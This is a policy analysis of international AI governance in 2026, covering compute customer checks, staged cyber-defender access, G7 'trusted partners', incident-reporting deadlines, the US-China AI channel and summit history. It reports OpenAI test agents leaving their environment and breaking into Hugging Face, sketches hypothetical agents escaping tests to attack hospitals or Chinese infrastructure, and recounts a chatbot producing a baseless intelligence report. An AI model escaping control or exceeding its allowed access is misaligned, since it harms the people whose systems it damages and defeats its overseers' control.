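Suppose companies in ten countries rent out computing power. Nine of the countries have checks that catch 90% of dangerous buyers, and the tenth has checks that catch 10%. Dangerous buyers have good reason to choose the tenth country, where 90% of them get through. If they chose a country at random, only 18% would. Companies in the strict countries also lose honest customers who dislike paperwork, so those countries' governments come under pressure to relax the rules.

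Careful countries can also create a gap if their thresholds differ. For example, if one country checks orders above 10^25 operations and its neighbour checks only those above 10^26, a buyer who wants 6 × 10^25 can avoid the check by ordering from the neighbour. This is the best argument for Microsoft's common triggers.

The problem is smaller than it looks for training frontier models, because most countries don't have enough advanced chips to rent out. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it could cover a large share of the market alone. A lax country is more dangerous as a place to buy access to a finished model, because a reseller there needs an internet connection and a company registration but no data centre.

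Customer checks triggered by large computing orders would also miss most thieves. A stolen model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated network attack. That is about 125,000 times less than a trigger of 10^25 operations. Thieves don't need the computation used to train the model, so these checks can't make up for poor protection of the weights.

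Cloud customers may also object to a provider monitoring their work or sharing their details with foreign governments. Microsoft sells cloud computing and says it already runs such checks on its own AI platform, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor. Microsoft proposes that larger providers share their tools with smaller ones to address this. The American part of the plan may stall. KBY Technologies, relaying other outlets' reports, writes that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill.

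### Giving defenders a head start

In staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to vetted defenders before the public can use it. The aim is for them to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers get a comparable model.

Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, and chose the defenders itself. In mid-June, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that no European bank had received Mythos, although security experts thought it could greatly strengthen attacks on banks. The European Union was still seeking access just to study the model. European banks could benefit from fixes to software that both they and the chosen companies used, but they couldn't use Mythos to search their own systems.

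OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to more people. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and can examine software without its source code. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

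That month OpenAI also published a cybersecurity action plan. Its central argument, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, was that advanced models should not be limited to a small approved group. OpenAI planned to extend access to all levels of American government, companies that protect large numbers of users, and smaller operators of critical infrastructure. In June it began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into products for their customers (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)), and expanded that partner programme in August.

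Working through security companies is a good way to reach a hospital or town council that could never get onto a vetted list itself. It also means OpenAI no longer deals directly with everyone its model protects, so the security companies have to do some of the checking.

A wider list reaches more defenders but creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting a hostile user in, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

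P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of failing to protect its access, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for 10 organisations, 39% for 50 and 95% for 300. A wide list may be worth the risk if the organisations use the model over the internet, because the developer can close a misused account within minutes. But a failure cannot be undone if they hold the weights. Developers should therefore be far more willing to grant accounts than to share copies of the weights.

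Early access is useful only if defenders can act on what they find. Zorz describes a researcher who used OpenAI's Codex agent to find a critical flaw in OpenJDK, a widely used version of the Java platform, in about an hour. The researcher had a working attack roughly two hours later, for less than $200. Repairs take longer because someone has to test them. Microsoft concedes that rushing out fixes has cut testing short and caused IT outages. More testers and better update systems would help defenders at least as much as a few more weeks of early access.

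### The G7's "trusted partners"

Allies' worries about access became urgent at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after an American export-control order had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Several delegates asked American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners". One of the diplomats who described the talks to Rose and colleagues said the partners might be countries or companies.

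The summit talks produced no such scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but they had only discussed trusted-partner access, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The G7 has no formal powers, so even a firmer promise would have needed action by the US government. An exemption became less urgent when Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, but the allies still had no assurance about the next order.

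Some of them concluded that they should depend less on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). If the plan succeeds, more countries will have frontier developers, and there will be more sets of weights to guard. An access rule meant to improve security could therefore weaken it in the long run.

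It is difficult to decide whether to approve partners by country or by company. If the United States approved France as a whole, for example, American officials would have to trust French checks on every bank and laboratory. They could be stricter by approving companies one by one, but small firms would wait behind large ones, and a foreign government could never be sure which of its essential services would be protected.

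### Secrecy, openness and suspicion

Strong security makes outside scrutiny harder. Every evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another possible leak, and a company can use that as an excuse to keep out people it finds inconvenient. But evaluators don't usually need a copy of the weights. They can work on the company's premises, or send tests to the model and receive the answers, while the weights stay with the company. Governments could handle security in a similar way, by having an inspector examine a company's defences and publish the level it has reached, but keep secret the details that would help thieves. Outsiders would then know more about the company's security than they do now.

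There is no such compromise for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights that other companies are trying to protect. Publishing a model that is well behind the frontier adds little danger and benefits many smaller organisations. Microsoft says new rules should not burden such models. For more capable ones, Smith suggests customer checks by cloud providers could add a layer of protection. These checks would catch someone who rents a data centre to run or retrain a dangerous open model, but not someone who owns enough hardware to do so. Models with today's frontier abilities also tend to become small enough for such hardware before long. Whether a model is too dangerous to publish should therefore be decided before its developer releases the weights.

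Giving only allies access to frontier models makes excluded countries suspicious. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a wider agreement would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect preparations for attack, because a model that finds flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit. Secret findings raise the same suspicion, including the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed to the US government before the public in December 2026.

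Giving a rival models that can carry out attacks would be reckless, but sharing software fixes is much safer. Software makers can send the same fix to every country at once, so a browser patch protects users in both Beijing and Paris.

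## How quickly can countries respond when a dangerous capability or incident appears?

A developer can switch off a closed model quickly, and in June 2026 the US government forced one developer to do so. Warning other countries takes longer, and usually nobody has a duty to do it. In the first hours of an incident, the people who know what happened often work for a single company, and most governments have no right to question them. Sharing a finished fix is fairly easy, because by then somebody has found and understood the problem.

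### Who can act at each step?

| Step | Who can act today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer sees the model's logs, and the victim sees the damage | Nobody watches open-weight models that people run on their own machines |
| Confirm | The developer, or a testing institute if the developer gives it access | Most governments cannot demand a foreign company's logs |
| Notify | Developers report to the EU and California, and to New York from 1 January 2027 | Few other governments receive such reports |
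| Contain | The developer switches the model off, a cloud provider cuts off a customer, victims repair their systems | Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public |
| Inform other states | Any government that chooses to | No general duty to pass on a warning |
| Learn | Companies, institutes and the UN's scientific panel publish analyses | No international body can demand the evidence |

Confirming an incident can require information from several companies. For example, a bank in Kenya might notice an intrusion from rented servers in Ireland. The cloud provider knows who rented the servers, and an American developer knows what its model did there. If the bank, the provider and the developer each need a working day, the bank learns what attacked it on the third day. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network in about five hours.

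A dangerous capability may not have harmed anyone yet, so often only the developer knows about it. Incident laws mostly define an incident by the harm it causes, so a company that discovers such a capability in testing may have no incident to report.

### Three cases from 2026

In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face did some of the containment itself. The UN's scientific panel published its analysis on 21 September.

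It isn't clear whether OpenAI or American officials directly warned any foreign government, or how many hours passed before anyone outside the two companies knew. Other governments had reason to want a warning, since people all over the world download models from Hugging Face and would need to know whether the files were safe.

California's law might not have required a report even if it had applied to the model. Its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify.

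The second case is the American export-control order that barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It came on Friday 12 June, and both models were unavailable to everyone until 1 July, 19 days later. There is no sign that Washington warned its allies first, and at the G7 summit the following week their delegates asked for an exemption.

The order contained the models quickly, but foreign governments also needed to know why the models had been withdrawn. They should have been checking their own networks if the models were doing harm, but had nothing to check if the Americans simply didn't want foreigners to have them. An unexplained withdrawal leaves other countries unable to tell which case to prepare for, and it also cuts off any of their defenders who were using the models to repair software.

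On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

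The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. It is not clear when the briefing took place or who else received one. Any government that wasn't briefed learned of the problem along with everyone else, and still didn't know which algorithms to worry about.

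Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to keep the methods quiet, because anyone who has stored encrypted messages might be able to read them with a working attack. But they could safely tell everyone to move to the newer standards sooner without explaining the attack.

In all three cases, what foreign governments heard depended on the choices of American companies and officials. Close allies did better than other countries in the cryptography case, but being an ally didn't help much on 12 June.

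### Which governments have heard by day 3 and day 15?

Suppose that in March 2027 a large Californian developer discovers that its agents, working for customers, have shut down hospital networks in New York, France, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Some patients are injured. The developer stops the agents the same day (day 0) and makes each report as late as the law allows.

New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. The EU's AI Act asks for reports "without undue delay", and its code of practice sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

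- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to people's health.

| Government | Deadline | Heard by day 3? | Heard by day 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | 2 or 5 days | Only if the disruption is irreversible | Yes |
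| California | 15 days | No | Yes |
| US federal government | None in AI law | Only if New York or the company passes it on | Probably, through a state |
| Britain, Japan, Kenya | None in AI law | No | No |

If the French hospitals can restore their systems, the two-day deadline may not apply, and New York could be the only government in the table that has heard about the incident by day 3. California's 24-hour rule covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and this developer could argue that the danger ended when it stopped the agents.

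The hospitals in Kenya know that their computers have failed and may report it to their own authorities. British hospitals that lost personal data would have to tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours. Those reports would describe the damage, but the evidence of what the agents did and whether they might do it again is in the developer's logs in California.

California's law lets the state share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients. Britain, Japan and Kenya all belong to the Network that tests models jointly, so their experts know one another, but that doesn't oblige them to call one another when an incident occurs.

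The deadlines also don't start until the company notices the incident. If this company took ten days to link the failures to its agents, its reports would be due on day 13 in New York and day 25 in California.

A shorter reporting deadline would help, up to a point. After six hours, a company may know only that hospitals are failing and that its AI agents were connected to them. The best rule would probably require a few lines within hours, marked as unconfirmed, and a full report later.

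Microsoft also wants countries to agree on what each report contains. At present, a company might describe the same failure as a cyberattack in one report and a malfunction in another, and two governments comparing the reports might not realise they were about the same event.

### What did the United States and China agree?

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The differences are small but they all point the same way:

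- The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed on establishing it.
- The American text has the next exchange happening "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".
- The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

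The White House described something slightly more finished than Beijing did, but both texts say only that the countries agreed to establish an AI safety channel. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

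The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) retells a CNN story of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot that spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

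Two days after CNN published the story, American and Chinese officials met in New York for eight hours. Huxiu infers that the incident led to the channel, but neither government has linked the two, and the timing could be a coincidence because the summit was already close.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release, and that their dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain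 Unclear* (2026).

The official Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November leaves it unclear whether the November exchange took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no session of the AI dialogue and doesn't say whether the channel had opened. The two leaders did discuss AI. According to the account, Xi said that the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and should keep it under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the countries' relationship as a whole.

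BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a firmer outcome, an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Nothing in Xinhua's account supports this, and "minimum guardrails" is too vague to show what either side would have to do. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that day that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. On this evidence, the leaders repeated their interest, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. If it did, its results are not public.

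### What would make the channel work?

Rapid international action would be most valuable if an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started damaging a power company's computers in China. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American IP addresses. They might well assume that the American government had ordered it, and they would have to decide within hours whether to hit back.

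An American official could tell Chinese officials that the attack is a test gone wrong, that the company has stopped the agent, and which addresses to block. But first the company must tell the American government, somebody there must have the authority to call Beijing without waiting for a week of meetings, and somebody in Beijing must answer. None of these steps is certain. Even when two countries have a way to talk, one may choose not to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

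Countries should start talking before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case for the United States and China in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 is a good model. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could translate written text with care, and operators sent test messages every hour. American and Chinese teams could likewise exchange a routine message every day and practise with an invented incident every few months.

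China and the United States also need to agree on when to call. According to Huxiu, they had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and China did not want the United States to define it alone. That worry is reasonable, but the two sides could work without a perfect definition by listing a few events that always require a message, such as a model operating outside its developer's control in the other country's networks, and letting either side call about anything else.

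The cargo ship case shows why that list matters. EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan as prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. An analyst who believes a false report doesn't think there has been an incident, so nobody would have used the channel until after the troops had boarded. The channel could then have helped explain the mistake, but the senior analyst who reread the report was the better protection.

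### What did governments agree after Chernobyl?

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. The delay caused outrage, but it was shorter than the 72 hours New York allows for reporting AI incidents.

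Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force a month later. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the first day, during the Cold War, so rivals can quickly agree on a duty to report accidents when one has just frightened them.

The convention covers accidents whose radioactive release could matter for safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then provide information that helps others limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own available at all hours. A state may mark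 information as confidential. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they can do so voluntarily.

Much of this would suit AI. Under the convention, a state tells others what happened and what they need to know to protect themselves, but it doesn't have to give up its reactors. Countries could copy the contact points and the list of facts almost unchanged.

The duty to report nuclear accidents rests partly on the fact that neighbours will find out anyway, as the Soviet Union could not hide a radioactive cloud from Sweden. A government that stays silent about an AI incident has a better chance of keeping it secret, because victims of an attack may never learn which model was involved, or that one was involved at all.

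Governments also license reactors and know where they are, whereas an AI agent can run on rented machines in several countries at once, and its developer's government may know less about it than the developer's customers do. An agent can cross a continent in a fraction of a second, while a radioactive cloud takes days. A detailed account of an AI-assisted attack might also help the country that receives it to carry out another, which isn't a risk when warning a neighbour about a radioactive leak.

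Under the convention, the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it could matter to others, and that state has the most reason to play it down. An AI version would probably have the same weakness.

### Proposals to prepare in advance

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety frameworks set out fairly well when a company will tighten its own safeguards, but do a bad job of setting out what everyone should do once those safeguards have failed. As with security, each company prepares too little because most of the benefit goes to others, so in a crisis people would be having the most important conversations for the first time.

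Mengesha bases part of the argument on climate change experiments in which players pay into a shared fund to avoid a catastrophe that strikes if the fund is too small. When players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even though they all want to avoid the catastrophe. Mengesha thinks AI developers are in a similar position, since they disagree about where the danger lies and can't see how others would respond to it.

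The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, and the participants would practise carrying out the plans.

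Somebody should compare different organizations' response plans, because they can conflict. For example, a developer might plan to shut its model down worldwide if the model causes serious harm, while a hospital group might plan to use that same model to find and repair the damage after a cyberattack. Both plans are sensible, but the hospital group can't use the model once the developer has shut it down. Users of Anthropic's models experienced a version of this problem in June, when the models became unavailable over a weekend.

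Mengesha suggests that companies could put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would discourage empty promises, but it would also encourage companies to file triggers that are almost impossible to meet, much as the American laws reward vague safety frameworks. The cheaper parts of the plan look more useful: a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer for the plans, and regular exercises. These could begin in one country or between two allies, with procedures similar enough to be combined later. Mengesha concedes that participants might still file plans they can't carry out, or mistake a filed plan for readiness.

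Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices in Paris, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave the parent platform five days to stop. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

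The article proposes a rapid response network of national AI institutes that includes China. Members would have to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. Pairs and groups of countries would also sign agreements to notify one another and to respond as far as their own laws allow. The article argues that governments could set these up within months, without a new treaty organisation.

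The proposal is good, but Grok is an odd case to base it on. Governments knew about the images, which were public, and major jurisdictions responded within days, but they lacked the power to make a foreign company stop everywhere. Faster notification would have changed little, though the agreed minimum response might have helped. The Hugging Face breach and the hospital example support the network better, because in those cases a company holds the vital facts. Even then, an institute such as AISI can share only what developers choose to give it.

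Microsoft makes the most practical proposals. Countries would name contact points, use the same incident categories and report fields, set up secure channels and run joint exercises, building on existing arrangements where possible. Just Security mentions one such arrangement, the round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only parties to the convention can use it, and only for police cooperation.

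Microsoft also wants governments to treat three kinds of communication differently. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents. They would work with officials to contain ongoing incidents. They could also share near misses and warning signs with some legal protection, so that disclosing them didn't lead to a fine. Most of the learning would come from this last category, because there should be many more near misses than disasters.

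According to Zorz, the company would extend reporting to firms that use AI as well as firms that build it, with a 72-hour deadline. In the hospital example, if Britain, Japan and Kenya each adopted the rule, their own hospitals would have to report by day 3, and the governments could then go to the developer with specific questions. The rule would also extend the burden of reporting to thousands of organisations that have never trained a model, including Microsoft's customers.

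### False alarms, secrecy and misuse

If a system reports every incident, people may soon stop reading its reports. CLTR, a British organisation, counted 306 incidents in July 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system, according to Huxiu. If one of those had been severe, and officials had raised the alarm for it but also wrongly for 5% of the other 305, they would have sent about 15 false alarms with the real one. After a few such months, the recipients would start to ignore the alarms.

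Matching what an alert requests to the strength of the evidence is better than requiring stronger evidence for every alert, which would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings. An early notice could ask another country only to check its networks, which does little harm if the notice is wrong, and officials could save requests to shut something down for confirmed cases. They should also withdraw false alarms openly so that recipients can learn how reliable the sender is.

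Secrecy is harder to deal with. A company that reports a failure may expect lawsuits and lost customers, so laws give it some protection. California, for instance, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Governments will also hesitate to tell even their allies about an incident that involves a flaw their spies are using or a model their armed forces rely on. Reporting forms won't change that, and a notification agreement that ignored it would lose credibility at the first serious test. It would be more honest for the agreement to exclude some military matters openly, as the nuclear convention does, while keeping a duty to warn people in immediate danger.

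A rival could also exploit a warning by learning which defences had failed, or by repeating an attack before everyone had repaired their systems. The sender can reduce this risk by including only what the recipient needs: which systems are affected, how to recognise the problem, how to stop it and whom to call. Some risk remains, as it does with published fixes.

A government could also lie, either by inventing a danger to make a rival switch off a useful system or by describing its own spying as an AI test that went wrong. An official in Beijing who receives the call can't rule that out, but can block the addresses on the list and see whether the attack stops.

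## Which group of countries can agree in time?

A small group of capable countries can usually agree on more, and sooner, than a large one, but a large group has more legitimacy and leaves fewer places where a developer or reseller can avoid the rules.

Suppose an agreement needs every member's consent, and each country independently has a 95% chance of giving it within a year. The chance that all n countries agree is:

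P = 0.95ⁿ

If each country independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept is 90% for two countries, 63% for nine, 36% for twenty and about 1% for 88. The real odds for a large group are better, because governments tend to follow one another. Negotiators can also raise the odds by weakening the text. If it requires so little that each country has a 99.9% chance of accepting it, the chance that all 88 sign rises to 92%.

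A small group only helps if it has the right members. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and a group that includes neither covers less than a fifth of it.

### Which tasks need which countries?

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided international work on AI into eight tasks. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They did not give each task a fixed membership, but their arguments suggest one:

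| Task | Countries it needs most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Those with frontier developers | Researchers need the models and the computing power |
| Consensus on risks | As many regions as possible | Governments distrust findings from a body that left them out |
| Building frontier AI together | Those that can pay and keep it secure | The cost is high, and so is the danger of leaks |
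| Spreading access to AI | Developers' countries and recipients | Recipients know what they need |
| Setting safety standards | Frontier states first, others later | Standards must keep up with the models |
| Helping countries apply standards | Those with little expertise | They would otherwise become the gaps |
| Checking compliance | Every state that trains frontier models | Any state outside the checks could undercut the rest |
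| Controlling inputs | Makers of chips and chip-making machines | There are few of them |

Ho and colleagues grouped these tasks into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, which Yoshua Bengio's annual report and the UN panel now do between them. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, and the Network of testing institutes does a little of that. There is no real equivalent yet of the other two, a Governance Organization that would set standards and perhaps check compliance, and a Collaborative that would give many countries access to advanced models.

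Speed matters most for the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues expected standard-setting to be slow, so they thought a small group of frontier states, or of like-minded states with the right expertise, might have to handle urgent risks first. They also noted that a small group can decide more easily but may then find it harder to recruit the countries it left out.

In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It published its first forty recommendations the next year, and many states that aren't full members now follow its rules because they think doing so is in their interest. Countries have a stronger incentive to follow aviation rules, because others can close their airspace to flights from places that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could restrict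 imports of AI from uncertified states in the same way.

That would work better for closed models than for open-weight ones. A government can block a company's paid service, though its own hospitals and banks then lose it too. It can't do much about model weights that people have already downloaded.

### The summits after Bletchley

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that named safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals. They also promised to link their safety institutes, which led to the Network. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China took part that day but did not sign.

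This was the closest that governments had come to a shared capability threshold. They meant to develop it in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but France, the host, had other priorities. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit and announced €109 billion of private investment, and the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that dealt largely with access, jobs and energy. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the event as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI and judged that the appetite for significant regulation had faded.

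The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says Britain contributed significantly at Bletchley but argues that its policy has since changed sharply, with major consequences for AI safety.

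India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries signed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration consists of voluntary initiatives, many of which aim to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, each promised to invest around $100 billion. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

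| Text | Who agreed | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Severe risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Access, jobs, sustainability |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Spreading the benefits |
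| G20 ministers, September 2026 | G20 members present | Yes | Yes | Innovation and adoption |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No | No | Safety and security of frontier AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 countries | Yes | No | Protecting AI technology |

The two powers have both signed three of these seven texts, and none of the three obliges a developer to do anything. Seven texts are too few to prove that they will never accept a firm duty together, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

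### The American case for national rules

G20 technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the US would press members not to create any new bodies for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026, citing Reuters). American officials also asked them to avoid new rules (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). They argued in particular against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve AI products in advance as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They said it would delay new products and undermine innovation (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026).

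The ministers' statement was close to this position. The G20 (2026) ministers asked each country to set its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, though they allowed for international discussions. They wrote that competition, alongside standards, can help produce secure and trustworthy models, and that consumers will decide which models suit them best. They did not mention frontier models or loss of control.

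They also adopted a set of policy guidelines, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these guidelines, governments should rely on each sector's existing rules where they can, write new rules only to fill gaps, and take into account what is lost by adopting a technology late or never. International cooperation should be voluntary.

There is a serious argument for this. A medical regulator understands hospitals better than a global AI body would, and a country that tries a bad rule can drop it after seeing its neighbours do better, which it couldn't do if every country had adopted the same rule. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance when a tired radiologist misses a tumour that a model would have found. And companies compete on reliability, because a bank won't keep paying for a model that invents account balances.

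Competition protects people much less well when the victim isn't the customer. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack didn't choose the attacker's model and can't punish its developer by buying a different one. National rules may also fail to protect people from a model developed abroad, as Ho and colleagues point out. The American government doesn't rely on consumers to control this kind of danger. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

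Stan reports that in the same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for dangers to the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. This is another argument for international bodies, because a single country's regulator would have trouble seeing a danger that moves between banks in twenty countries.

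US policy may be less settled than the statement suggests. Curi reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home (*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, 2026). But its position at the G20 was clear, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result a "historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

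### What China, Europe and the middle powers want

China's delegate in Chapel Hill, the vice-minister of commerce Jiang Chenghua, accepted the same statement but described a different goal. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that Jiang argued for a fair global system of AI governance based on broad consensus, with standards set mainly through the United Nations. Jiang also presented open-source AI as the way to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

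China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, sees WAICO as an attempt to set the rules for using AI as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

China's approach to AI involves more than rivalry. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had explicitly called for measures to keep AI under human control. But as China's open-weight models become more capable, its aim of publishing them conflicts more with its aim of keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals.

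The UN route is also slow. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, warns that the UN's search for consensus can weaken AI agreements until they contain only what every country will accept. Critics said the same of the UN's Global Digital Compact. American withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization have weakened the UN system further.

The European Union holds that binding law should come first. The EU AI Act already applies to American and Chinese companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, so the EU can set duties for them without anyone else's agreement. It would gain from an international deal mainly if the deal brought other countries' rules closer to its own. But European governments don't always act together. France has pushed for investment at some meetings and for safety at others, and neither the EU nor Germany signed the declaration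 France organised in November.

"Middle powers" are countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain, which have money and expertise but don't control frontier AI. Canada went to Chapel Hill arguing for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly see the need to work together and urges Britain to help.

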